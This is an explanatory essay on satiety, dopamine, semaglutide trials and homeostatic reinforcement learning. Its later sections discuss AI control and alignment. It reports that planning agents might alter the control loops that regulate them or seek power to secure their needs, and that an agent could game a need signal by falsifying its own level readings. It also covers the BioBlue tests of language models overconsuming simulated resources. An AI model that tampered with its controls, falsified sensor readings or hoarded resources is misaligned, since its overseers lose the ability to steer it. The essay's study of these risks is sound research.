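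### How need reaches the dopamine signal

Recordings from dopamine neurons suggest that the body's needs affect the learning signal as well as how much an animal eats. If fullness only made the animal stop eating, each bite it had already taken could still have strengthened the behavior as much as ever.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, kept mice without water overnight and then let them drink for five minutes. Of the dopamine neurons they recorded, 22 percent became active while the mice licked. A second wave of activity, in 39 percent of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first lick, when the bottle was gone. The timing matched the absorption of water into the blood. Water delivered into the stomach produced a similar late response, so the mice did not need to taste it. This late response was smaller if the mice had not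 been thirsty beforehand.

The same researchers gave mice salty water that eventually dehydrates them. Inexperienced mice drank about as much of it as of plain water. Their dopamine neurons responded as usual during drinking, when signals from the mouth predicted a benefit, but the rest of the body did not get that benefit, and the second wave never came.

An animal can correct that kind of mistake only by connecting a drink with effects that come much later. Grove and colleagues tested whether the late dopamine response helps by making two fluids differ only in how well they rehydrated the mice. The mice quickly came to prefer the more hydrating one, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after each drink. The late signal therefore both registers that thirst has passed and changes what the animal chooses next time.

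Food also produced late responses, mostly in different neurons. Some responded while a liquid meal was entering the gut, and others after most of it had reached the blood. Information about water passes through the lateral hypothalamus, and silencing one type of neuron there abolished the late response to water. Artificially activating the brain's thirst neurons had little effect on dopamine neurons by itself, but it made them respond more strongly when water arrived. Activating hunger neurons had the same effect on responses to nutrients.

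Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where Grove worked, then tested whether need also affects responses to cues that predict food and water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into one port for food after one tone and into another for water after a different tone. After a night without food, the mice earned the reward on 68 percent of food trials and 29 percent of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 28 percent of food trials and 70 percent of water trials.

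Dopamine responses shifted in the same way. In hungry mice, the response to the food tone was about 1.6 times as large as the response to the water tone. In thirsty mice, the response to the water tone was about 1.9 times as large as that to the food tone. Most of the neurons responded to both tones. The researchers then activated hunger neurons in mice that had eaten freely. Responses to the food tone more than doubled, exceeding those in mice that were actually hungry, while responses to the water tone did not reliably change.

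These results suggest that satiety can reduce a learned behavior without erasing it. Suppose a hungry mouse has learned that a tone predicts a pellet worth 1, and eating lowers the pellet's worth to 0.4. If the prediction stayed at 1, each further pellet would produce an error of −0.6. The mouse would begin to unlearn what the tone means and have to relearn it when it was next hungry. If satiety lowers the prediction along with the reward, the error stays near zero and the mouse works less without forgetting anything. The Knight laboratory's findings fit the second possibility better, because the mice's responses to the tones changed with their needs from one test day to the next.

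Expectation only stops a behavior from growing stronger, but satiety makes it less frequent until the need returns. Some artificial agents are built to imitate this, with rewards that depend on simulated needs. In the mice, though, satiety was only partly effective, since the tone for the reward they did not need still produced a clear dopamine response.

### Why tasty food prolongs eating

People who are no longer hungry often keep eating if the food is good enough, which psychologists sometimes call the salted-nut phenomenon. In *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in mice that always had ordinary food in their home cages. In two-hour sessions, the mice could lick a spout for Ensure, a sweet liquid food, which alternated every two minutes between full strength and 20 percent strength. The mice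 began about as many bouts of licking with either version, but each bout lasted longer at full strength. Making full-strength Ensure bitter shortened the bouts, although its nutrients were the same.

Dopamine neurons stayed active throughout each bout of eating and were more active when the food tasted better. Hunger increased this activity, and an injection that made the mice feel ill reduced it. The activity also declined modestly over the two hours, probably because the mice were filling up.

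Zhu and colleagues then used light to raise dopamine activity whenever a mouse licked the diluted drink, adjusting the light to imitate the response to full-strength Ensure. This made the bouts longer, and suppressing the neurons during licking made them shorter. Neither treatment changed how often the mice started to eat, and stimulation that did not coincide with licking had no effect on how much they ate. This helps explain why earlier experiments, which stimulated dopamine neurons regardless of what the animal was doing, found that stimulation reduced eating.

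Within a bout, eating is a self-reinforcing loop. A lick brings a good taste, the taste helps keep dopamine activity high, and that activity makes another lick more likely. This loop works over seconds, unlike the slower one that strengthens a behavior through learning. If each stimulated bout had also taught the mice to lick for longer, the bouts should have lengthened over the session, but they did not, even when the researchers used stronger light.

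The next experiments tested what happens when a satiety signal opposes the loop. Glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) is a hormone that the small intestine releases and some brain cells also make. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, activates GLP-1's receptors for much longer than the hormone does. On the first day of semaglutide treatment, before the mice had lost weight, they started fewer bouts of drinking Ensure and stopped sooner. Their dopamine neurons also responded less. Using light to restore dopamine activity to its pre-drug level made the bouts longer again.

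The researchers then raised the dose each day. The mice lost weight, but their consumption of Ensure eventually returned to its pre-treatment level, and their dopamine responses recovered with it. From the fourth to the sixth day, suppressing dopamine neurons during licking reduced consumption again, so the recovered activity was helping to sustain the eating.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that weight loss provoked a response that defends body weight, and that this response raised dopamine activity. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of weight loss from those of higher doses or of the mice becoming used to the drug, because all three happened at the same time. The researchers also did not assign mice at random or hide the treatment from the experimenters. They also note that people on GLP-1 drugs report fewer cravings for palatable food, but studies have not found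 significant changes in how much sweet food they eat.

A bigger puzzle is why satiety so often fails in ordinary life. Cassidy and Tong (2017), in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, point out that laboratory mice keep a normal weight for life on standard chow but become obese on a diet high in fat and carbohydrate. They suggest that foods such as cheesecake combine attractive features in concentrations that never occurred together in nature, and so overwhelm the negative feedback. Zhu's results offer a possible mechanism, since dopamine activity opposes the signals to stop more strongly when the food tastes better. But those results come from sessions of two hours at most, and do not show that longer bouts of eating cause obesity.

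### Semaglutide and alcohol

Hunger and satiety also affect how animals respond to rewards other than food. Hunger made many of Olds's rats press a lever faster for electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Cassidy and Tong, hungry mice respond more strongly to cocaine and amphetamine, and leptin, which signals that the body has enough fat, makes animals less inclined to seek these drugs. If satiety weakens the response to rewards in general, a drug that imitates a satiety hormone should also reduce alcohol drinking.

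*Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of those who drank alcohol when they started the drugs said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have cut back anyway.

A trial in Copenhagen shows why that matters. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 108 people with alcohol use disorder and obesity to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. The trial also offered everyone talking therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 26.4 percentage points with the placebo and by 41.1 with semaglutide. After adjustment for how much people drank at the start,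 the fall was 13.7 points larger with semaglutide, or about four days a month. A blood marker of alcohol use also fell only in the semaglutide group, so the result does not rest entirely on participants' own reports.

Two smaller trials also suggest this. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who were not trying to drink less. After about eight weeks, participants could drink their favorite alcoholic drink for two hours in a laboratory. Among the 25 with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less. In daily life, the semaglutide group had fewer drinks on the days they drank and reported less craving, but they drank on just as many days.

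The second trial, by Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado, tested daily semaglutide tablets in 50 people for eight weeks. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), participants taking it had fewer drinks on days when they drank and reported fewer cravings outside the laboratory. But when they held and smelled their favorite drink for three minutes, they craved it about as much as people on the placebo.

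Hendershot's result resembles the effect of satiety on a meal, because people started drinking as often as before but stopped sooner. Since alcohol contains calories, semaglutide may have reduced drinking by reducing appetite rather than by making alcohol less rewarding. Klausen and colleagues did not measure calorie intake and could not rule this out. In their semaglutide group, people who lost more weight also tended to reduce their heavy drinking more. Nausea, which affected 57 percent of those on semaglutide and 7 percent of those on the placebo, might also have put people off alcohol, although Klausen and colleagues consider this unlikely because the symptoms were mostly brief. Many participants may also have been able to tell which treatment they were getting from side effects and weight loss, which averaged 11 kilograms.

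In Schacht's trial, drinking fell without weight loss, according to the medical reference service epocrates. This is some evidence that weight loss isn't the whole explanation. But other GLP-1 drugs have given mixed results. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026) describes an earlier trial of exenatide that only 58 of 127 participants finished. It found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, though a later analysis suggested a benefit in people with obesity. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (2026) reports that alcohol intake after 12 weeks was about 29 percent lower with dulaglutide than with a placebo, but that figure came from a secondary analysis.

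Smoking tobacco or cannabis provides no calories, so it is a better test of whether the signal affects other rewards. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, cigarette use fell more with semaglutide than with the placebo. Among the 31 smokers in Klausen's, it fell by 2.5 cigarettes a day with semaglutide and 1.8 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 11 of Schacht's participants who used cannabis did so on fewer days with semaglutide. These groups are too small to show whether a satiety hormone weakens rewards unrelated to food.

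## Artificial agents with needs that can be met

Satiety makes an animal's next mouthful less rewarding. Most reinforcement learning agents have no equivalent, because the designer fixes the reward in advance and the hundredth point counts as much as the first. A designer can add satiety by making the reward depend on an internal quantity that the agent's actions change, such as a robot's battery charge.

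### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, expressed this idea mathematically. Homeostasis means keeping a quantity near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. Their agent has one or more internal quantities, each with a target, and its drive is the distance between the current levels and the targets. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive, and an outcome that increases drive is a punishment.

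Suppose an agent has a single quantity with a target of 10 and a current level of 4. Its drive is the square of the gap between the two, and each meal raises the level by 2.

| Meal | Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The meals are identical, but the first earns 20 and the fourth loses 4. An agent that can sense its level learns to eat three meals and then wait until the level drops. This limit is a true counterpart of satiety because it depends on the gap between what the agent has and what it needs, and closing that gap makes the behavior less likely.

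With several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each gap to a power *n*, add the results and take the *m*-th root:

*D* = (Σ |target − level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

When *n* > *m* > 1, a shortfall in one need reduces the reward for meeting another. For example, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 again give the squared gap when there is only one need. With these values, the first meal earns 20 if the agent has all the water it needs, about 11.5 if water is 6 below its target, and about 5 if water is 10 below. Real needs interfere with each other in a similar way. Hunger reduces sexual behavior, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

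The formula also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 gives a reward of 20, while a coin toss between nothing and a meal of 4 gives either 0 or 32, an average of 16. In a simulation where two places offered the same amount of food on average, Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

### Why the future has to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under their definition of reward, any policy that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the body most stable, in the sense that it minimizes discounted drive. Discounting multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, and the proof requires γ to be less than 1.

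The algebra is short. Write *D*₀ for drive at the start, *D*₁ for drive one step later, and so on. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next. Over an endless run in which drive stays within bounds, the discounted rewards add up to

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the sum in the second bracket, which is its discounted future drive.

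Without discounting, the total reward along any route equals the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent that eats three meals to go from level 4 to level 10 earns 20 + 12 + 4 = 36. An agent that first starves to level 0 and then eats five meals also earns 36, because the meals make up for the reward it lost by starving. With γ at 0.9, the direct route earns about 34 and the detour about 11.5.

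The same arithmetic removes one opportunity for reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners could score forever by circling because it never lost the points it gained. A homeostatic agent that goes hungry so that it can be rewarded for eating again ends each cycle at the level where it started. The reward for eating only cancels the earlier penalty for going hungry, and with discounting it falls slightly short.

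### From simulated temperatures to robots

An agent that learns by trial and error might reach a fatal state before it learns to avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with an agent that knew nothing at first and could move its internal level up or down by one unit at a time. It started at 30, and its target was 0. Each step away from the target brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that step at the same level. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the target. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the greatest deviation was 61. The agents stayed safe partly because their steps were small. If a single action could move the level by 100, an agent might reach a fatal state on its first attempt.

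Agents can also learn to act before a need arises. When animals repeatedly receive an injection of alcohol after a warning cue, the alcohol lowers their body temperature a little less each day. After eight days, experimenters gave the cue alone, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could choose to warm itself when the cue appeared, and it learned to do so because this kept its temperature closer to the target overall.

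Their model also accounts for the delay between eating and absorption. The agent estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive, and calculates the reward immediately from that estimate. An experiment on thirsty animals supports separating the estimated effect from the actual one. Pecking a key delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group pecked more and more, then tapered off as their thirst faded. The second group never developed the habit of pecking, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. In the model, pecking rises because the agent learns what the key does, and later falls because the agent no longer needs the water.

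More recent agents use deep neural networks. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews systems that learn from images and control simulated bodies, and one that worked on a real robot. The agents with simulated bodies learned to move around without being rewarded for it, because the things they needed were elsewhere. Yoshida carried out much of this research. The systems are research prototypes with a handful of needs.

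An agent with several needs can learn one combined value for each action or have a separate learner for each need. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner, and the learners competed to select the next action. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the results suggest that this arrangement is more efficient in complex environments, possibly because the learner responsible for water doesn't have to relearn anything when the agent becomes hungry.

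### Keeping food and water in separate accounts

An agent that stores only a total value for each option has trouble when its needs change. Suppose one path leads to a fruit bush with 8 units of food and 2 of water, and another to a stream with 1 unit of food and 6 of water. A hungry agent gives food full weight and water one-fifth weight, and a thirsty agent does the reverse.

| Option | Food | Water | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
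|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Stream | 1 | 6 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

An agent that learned only the totals while hungry would remember values of 8.4 for the bush and 2.2 for the stream. When it became thirsty, it would still go to the bush, and experience would gradually lower the bush's value to 3.6. Because 3.6 is still more than 2.2, the agent would never discover that the stream was now worth 6.2 unless it sometimes tried the other path.

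Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, avoid this by keeping the food and water columns separate. Their agent learns one value for each type of reward, using a separate prediction error for each. When it has to choose, it multiplies each value by the current need and adds the results:

*V* = *m*₁*V*₁ + *m*₂*V*₂ + …

Here *V*₁ might be the expected food and *m*₁ the agent's hunger. When thirst replaces hunger, the multipliers change, and the agent switches to the stream on its next choice without learning anything new.

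In a demonstration on a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, the agent wandered at random for 1,000 steps and learned three sets of values, one for each kind of reward. The sum of these sets, weighted equally, matched the values of an ordinary learner that had received all three rewards as one total. When the second reward lost half its worth and the third lost all of it, the agent could work out the new values at once.

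There is some evidence that dopamine neurons carry separate errors of this kind. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from a very small sample, 19 neurons in one monkey, and found that some responded more to pictures that predicted juice and others to pictures that predicted banana. In the mice that learned one tone for food and another for water, most dopamine neurons responded to both tones. That fits a version of the model in which each neuron carries a mixture of errors, but rules out one in which most neurons each carry only one error.

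The values add up correctly only if the policy stays the same. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by the paper's lead author, Beren Millidge, states this condition. Suppose that a path leads to a crossroads with one unit of food to the left and one unit of water to the right. An agent that turned left half the time during learning values the crossroads at 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water. When it is hungry but not thirsty, it still values the crossroads at 0.5, even though it would now turn left every time and get 1. It would therefore wrongly prefer another path with 0.7 units of food at the end. If each value instead came from the best policy for that reward alone, an agent that needed both would overvalue the crossroads at 2, because it can take only one turning.

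The paper's claim that its method extends instantly to the optimal values for a new need is too strong for cases like this one. The agent can still change its preferences at once, but it may have to learn more to find the best plan.

### Rats that suddenly approached the salt

An experiment that Robinson and Berridge published in 2013 is evidence that preferences can change instantly. As Millidge and colleagues describe it, rats learned to associate one lever with pleasant sugar water and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics the brain chemistry of salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever.

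A learner that had stored only a negative total for this lever would have avoided it until it tasted the salt and liked it. In Reward Bases, the rat could have learned that the lever predicts 5 units of salt. Changing the weight on salt from −1 to +1 would then change the lever's value from −5 to 5. This works only if the rat already tracked salt separately, and Millidge and colleagues leave open which types of reward are tracked that way.

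In the comments on Millidge's essay, one reader asked why an ordinary learner would not be enough if it received its own hunger level as an input. It could then learn to look for food only when its stomach was empty. Millidge agreed that this was possible but said it could not explain the salt experiment, because the rats had never been short of salt and so had no experience to learn from.

Another commenter thought that the rats were planning, using a model of the world to imagine the salt and how it would feel. Millidge accepted that the result is consistent with planning but thought a simpler mechanism was more likely, because the response seems basic enough for the older brain regions beneath the cortex to handle alone. Insects adjust to their needs without a cortex, which shows that a simple mechanism is possible but not that rats use one.

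The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because in both accounts the rat must remember that the lever goes with salt separately from how bad the salt tasted. The commenter who favored planning also proposed that the brain contains many small predictors, each trained to predict something specific, such as whether a taste of salt is coming, and called this at least vaguely similar to Reward Bases. The experiment can't distinguish the two accounts, because only one step connects the lever to the salt. A harder test would be to teach rats two steps on separate occasions and check whether they combined them at once when deprived of salt. Rats that plan could do this, but rats that rely on stored values could not, because they would never have learned a salt value for the full route.

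### Does satiety prove that reward learners can be controlled?

Millidge uses hunger and satiety to argue that there must be reinforcement learning algorithms that let an outside system adjust an agent's goals while it runs, without retraining it. Humans are intelligent and learn from reward, yet fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus change what people pursue several times a day, and people seldom resist the change. The algorithms are probably simple, because these circuits evolved long before the cortex.

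The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, because the mice in the two-tone experiment switched between food and water as their needs changed. A learner's preferences can therefore change quickly in response to a simple signal. But hunger only changes the weight of a goal that evolution had already built in. One commenter pointed out that humans are barely aligned with each other on average. Millidge answered that people follow their bodily needs closely but follow morality less reliably, because the hypothalamus has no direct drive for it. If he is right, engineers would need a dependable built-in signal for every kind of behavior they wanted to control, including kinds such as honesty that are harder to measure than blood sugar.

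Intelligent agents also probably won't leave such controls alone. In a footnote, Millidge mentions people with bulimia, who eat to quiet their hunger and then vomit, and suggests that many people would remove these control loops if they could, so that pleasure never wore off. People already use semaglutide to strengthen their own satiety signal because they want to weigh less. This may be sensible, but it shows that an agent that can plan can alter a circuit meant to regulate its behavior, which a rat can't do. The argument therefore supports adjustable goals in agents that cannot change the controls, but is much less reassuring about agents that can.

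Another objection is that an agent may seek power to keep its needs met. Millidge expects agents with limited goals to have little reason to seek power, since they can reach their goals without it. A commenter replied that this does not follow for agents that aim for a good enough result, and cited formal work on power-seeking. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem raises a similar concern, because their agent minimizes future drive as well as present drive. It may therefore have a reason to stockpile food or guard its supply long after it has eaten enough.

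Engineers would also have to combine policies as smoothly as Millidge's argument requires. Millidge cites a class of simplified problems in which adding two policies gives the best policy for the sum of their rewards. There are signs that this partly carries over to deep networks, but Millidge calls the evidence at large scale speculative. A commenter gave the counterexample of a car at a junction, where averaging a left turn and a right turn means driving straight ahead. In such cases the agent has to select one plan and suppress the other, as the brain's action-selection circuits may do.

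### Language models asked to stay in range

A prompt can describe a need to a language model even if training did not give the model one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could keep such simulated needs satisfied. Each model did ten runs of every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model read the current levels and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts it would consume.

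In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near its target while random disturbances pushed it up and down. Another task had two such quantities, which did not affect each other. In a third, the model had to harvest potatoes without taking so many that too few grew back. In the last, the model divided 10 units between two goods at each step, and each good gave less reward as the model accumulated more of it.

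Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two they frequently consumed far too much of one resource, often after handling both well for a while. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb until it was 232 too high. It consumed less towards the end, when it should have consumed nothing. In another run, it raised its consumption of one resource from 15 to 325 in steps of 5, and that quantity finished 10,978 above its target. In the steps printed in the paper, it kept the other quantity within 10 of its target, so it was still doing part of the task correctly.

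The task with diminishing rewards produced a different kind of crowding out. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its units fairly evenly, but from the eleventh step it put all 10 into the same good, and it ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefit of balancing the two goods improved performance considerably. In one run with that hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into one good from the sixth step.

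Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates. An accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), explains that averages would hide failures that began at different steps or affected different quantities. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but also reporting the number of failed runs would not have hidden anything. Without that number, "frequently" could mean three runs in ten or nine in ten. The post also reports that models usually did not recover once they had switched to maximizing one quantity. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) confirms that some did recover but calls this relatively rare, again without a number. The researchers have published the full logs, so others can count the failures and recoveries.

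BioBlue tested whether language models could keep following a description of a need. The models had frozen weights and received the reward only as a number in their text, which they could disregard. According to Pihlakas, they carried on even after the rewards had become negative. In Keramati and Gutkin's agent, a falling reward changes the values the agent uses to make its next choice. BioBlue therefore did not test homeostatic reinforcement learning, and it leaves open how the language models would behave if they had trained on a reward that depended on a need.

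### Copying their own mistakes

The researchers first suggested that language models have an underlying bias towards maximizing a single quantity without limit. The 2026 revision of BioBlue presents the results only as evidence about behavior and does not claim to identify the mechanism. One explanation it considers is that the models copied their own recent actions. A language model predicts how a text continues, and after 50 steps much of that text records its earlier actions. If it has consumed 5 units at each of the last ten steps, 5 is an obvious continuation.

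This would be a self-reinforcing loop that involves no reward, because each repetition adds another example to the context and makes the next repetition more likely. Several runs look like this. GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a repeating cycle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku consumed either 0 or 7 units for many steps when it could have chosen the exact amount it needed. The runaway growth from 15 to 325 also resembles the continuation of a number sequence. Schmied and colleagues found that language models tend to favor actions that appear often in their context.

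Copying explains why the failures continued better than it explains why they started. A model that only copied its past behavior would have kept up its early good behavior, so something else had to start the new pattern. A random disturbance or one oversized response might have been enough. The wording of the prompts is a weaker explanation. The prompts told the models to optimize for the best rewards, which might encourage maximizing, but the prompt for the single-quantity task used the same words, and both models mostly did well on that task.

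In June 2025, Pihlakas proposed tests that could show whether the model consumes too much because it copies its past actions. In one test, an experimenter deletes the record of those actions, since the current levels contain all the information needed for a good choice. If copying is the cause, the model should return to sensible amounts. If it still consumes more when a quantity is already far too high, something else is wrong. In another test, the experimenter inserts a false history of overconsumption into a successful run to see whether the model continues the pattern. The proposal contains no results.

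Both models date from 2024, and the researchers did most of the work in early 2025. The 2026 revision still covers only these two, so its results are weak evidence about what current models do. Other models of the same period had similar trouble in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong, some of them in repetitive "meltdowns" from which the model rarely recovered. As in BioBlue, a full context window did not seem to be the cause.

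Deleting the context ends this kind of loop in a model with frozen weights, but a model that keeps learning could carry it forward in its stored memory or weights.

### Ways around the limit

Building a need into an agent does not help if the agent can misjudge or falsify it. Keramati and Gutkin note that their theorem holds only if the agent's estimates of what each outcome will do are right on average. If an agent at level 4 finds a sweetener that tastes like a meal of 2 but adds nothing, every serving earns 20, because the level stays at 4. An agent that learned from the delayed effects, as mice do when they choose between drinks that hydrate them differently, could correct its estimate.

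If a robot instead falsified the level itself, by setting its battery reading permanently to the target, it would receive one large reward and then have no reason to recharge. It would not keep seeking more reward, but its battery would still run flat.

A target can also be too high to limit what the agent does. If the target is 1,000 and the agent can never get beyond 100, every gain reduces drive and the agent never has enough. Squaring the gap makes this worse. At level 50, a meal of 2 would give a reward of 3,796, compared with 20 in the original example, and this could easily outweigh the agent's other needs. A moving target can have a similar effect. Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostatic models with adjustable targets, and mention one that reproduces escalating cocaine use.

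Finally, the agent may have another objective with no limit. Suppose that each meal also earns 5 points on a separate score. With squared drive, the first meal beyond the target reduces the reward by 4 and the second by 12, so the agent eats one extra meal and stops. If drive were just the gap, every extra meal would reduce the reward by 2 and earn 5, so the agent would never stop. An unlimited objective can take over even if it has nothing to do with food. A fully charged robot that earns a point for every parcel it delivers has no reason to do anything else until its battery runs low. Similarly, more hours never count against a company that is paid for every hour people spend on its product. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing rewards for such objectives, so that each further parcel counts for less and neglected goals eventually become worth more than another parcel.

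## Hedonic adaptation and the return to baseline

A designer can make each additional parcel worth less to a delivery robot. In people, a reward often becomes less pleasant over time even though it hasn't changed. A pay rise is a pleasure for a few months, and then it starts to feel like ordinary salary. Psychologists call this fading hedonic adaptation, and it happens with unpleasant feelings too. Unlike satiety, which wears off before the next meal, hedonic adaptation can last as long as the cause of the feeling does.

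Adaptation should weaken the self-reinforcing loop to the extent that the pleasure of a behavior fades with repetition and people repeat the behavior for that pleasure. Both conditions are only partly true.

### Lottery winners

In the best-known study, the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978 compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through the phone book. The winners were not significantly happier and did not expect to be. The study became the standard example of the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people soon return to their usual level of happiness whatever happens to them.

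The design can't support such a strong conclusion. People who buy lottery tickets may differ from people in a phone book, and 22 winners is a very small sample. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts Brickman's result into an effect per $100,000 won. For Brickman's average prize, about $1.2 million in 2011 money, its figures imply a gain in happiness of 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 in either direction. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate loss of happiness to a large gain.

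Lindqvist and colleagues had much better data. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared only players who had the same chances of winning, so luck alone decided who won more. The survey's covering letter did not mention lotteries. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain did not fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations among people surveyed at least 11 years after the draw.

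The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could have been zero. Winners may have adapted more in how they felt than in how they judged their lives, or the money may never have improved their mood much. The survey can't separate these explanations because it would have missed any increase in happiness that faded within five years. An earlier British study by Apouey and Clark found that life satisfaction rose two years after a win but not sooner, which is the reverse of adaptation. But its average prize was only about $5,800, and its estimates were very imprecise.

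Adaptation to money therefore seems partial, and surveys can't show what causes it. Several processes can weaken the response to a repeated reward. Dopamine neurons adjust to the range of available rewards within seconds, an opposing emotional reaction can grow with repetition, and heavy drug use can shift the baseline.

### The same burst for ten times the juice

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded from 57 dopamine neurons in a monkey that had learned to associate each of three pictures with a different amount of juice. Two seconds after a picture appeared, the monkey had an even chance of getting that amount or nothing. The three amounts were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 millilitres.

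The expected amount was half the possible reward, so the largest reward exceeded expectation by 0.25 millilitres and the smallest by 0.025. If the neurons had signalled the plain prediction error, they should have responded ten times as strongly to the largest reward as to the smallest, but the responses looked the same. The neurons could distinguish the amounts, because larger drops produced larger bursts when no picture came first. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* reports a similar result in mice, whose dopamine release rose with the size of unannounced drops of water.

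A second monkey always received one of two amounts. A drop of 0.15 millilitres increased firing when the alternative was 0.05 millilitres and reduced it when the alternative was 0.5. People show a related effect. According to *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia, its change over time*, their value judgements and brain responses both rise more steeply with reward when the range of possible rewards is narrow.

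Möller, Manohar and Bogacz (2022), in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, turned this into a learning rule. Their learner divides each error by the usual spread of the rewards:

δ = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the reward, *m* is the learner's running estimate of the average reward, and *s* is its running estimate of the standard deviation. For Tobler's smallest reward this gives 0.025 / 0.025 = 1, and for the largest 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The estimate *s* rises when δ is above 1 or below −1, and falls when δ is closer to zero.

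Tobler's results would also fit a rule that divides by the range between the best and worst outcomes. Rothenhoefer and colleagues later distinguished the two rules using two sets of rewards with the same range but different standard deviations. Dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the same surprise when the standard deviation was smaller, as Möller's rule predicts.

The rule also predicts that animals already familiar with the amounts on offer should learn an action as quickly for 0.2 millilitres of juice as for 0.6. If that is right, a very large reward can't strengthen a behavior proportionally faster, which limits how fast a loop grows. The animal still values the larger reward more. In Tobler's experiment, the neurons' response to the juice itself no longer reflected the difference in amount, but they still responded more strongly to the pictures that signalled more juice, and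 the monkey licked more in anticipation.

This adjustment is also far too fast to explain why a new car stops being exciting. The pictures came in an unpredictable order, so the neurons adjusted again on every trial.

### A reaction of the opposite sign

To explain slower changes in feeling, Solomon and Corbit proposed in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974) that the nervous system automatically opposes strong feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, and that this opposition strengthens with use and weakens with disuse. Texas Wesleyan University's *Opponent-Process Theory & Motivation* gives the example of a parachutist who feels fear during the fall, then relief and mild euphoria after landing. With amphetamine, euphoria comes first and depression follows.

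Suppose a drug adds 10 points to someone's mood while it acts. The opposing reaction subtracts 2 points at first but 8 after months of use, and it outlasts the drug.

| | Mood before the dose | Mood on the drug | Mood after it wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| After months, taken during withdrawal | −8 | 2 | −8 |

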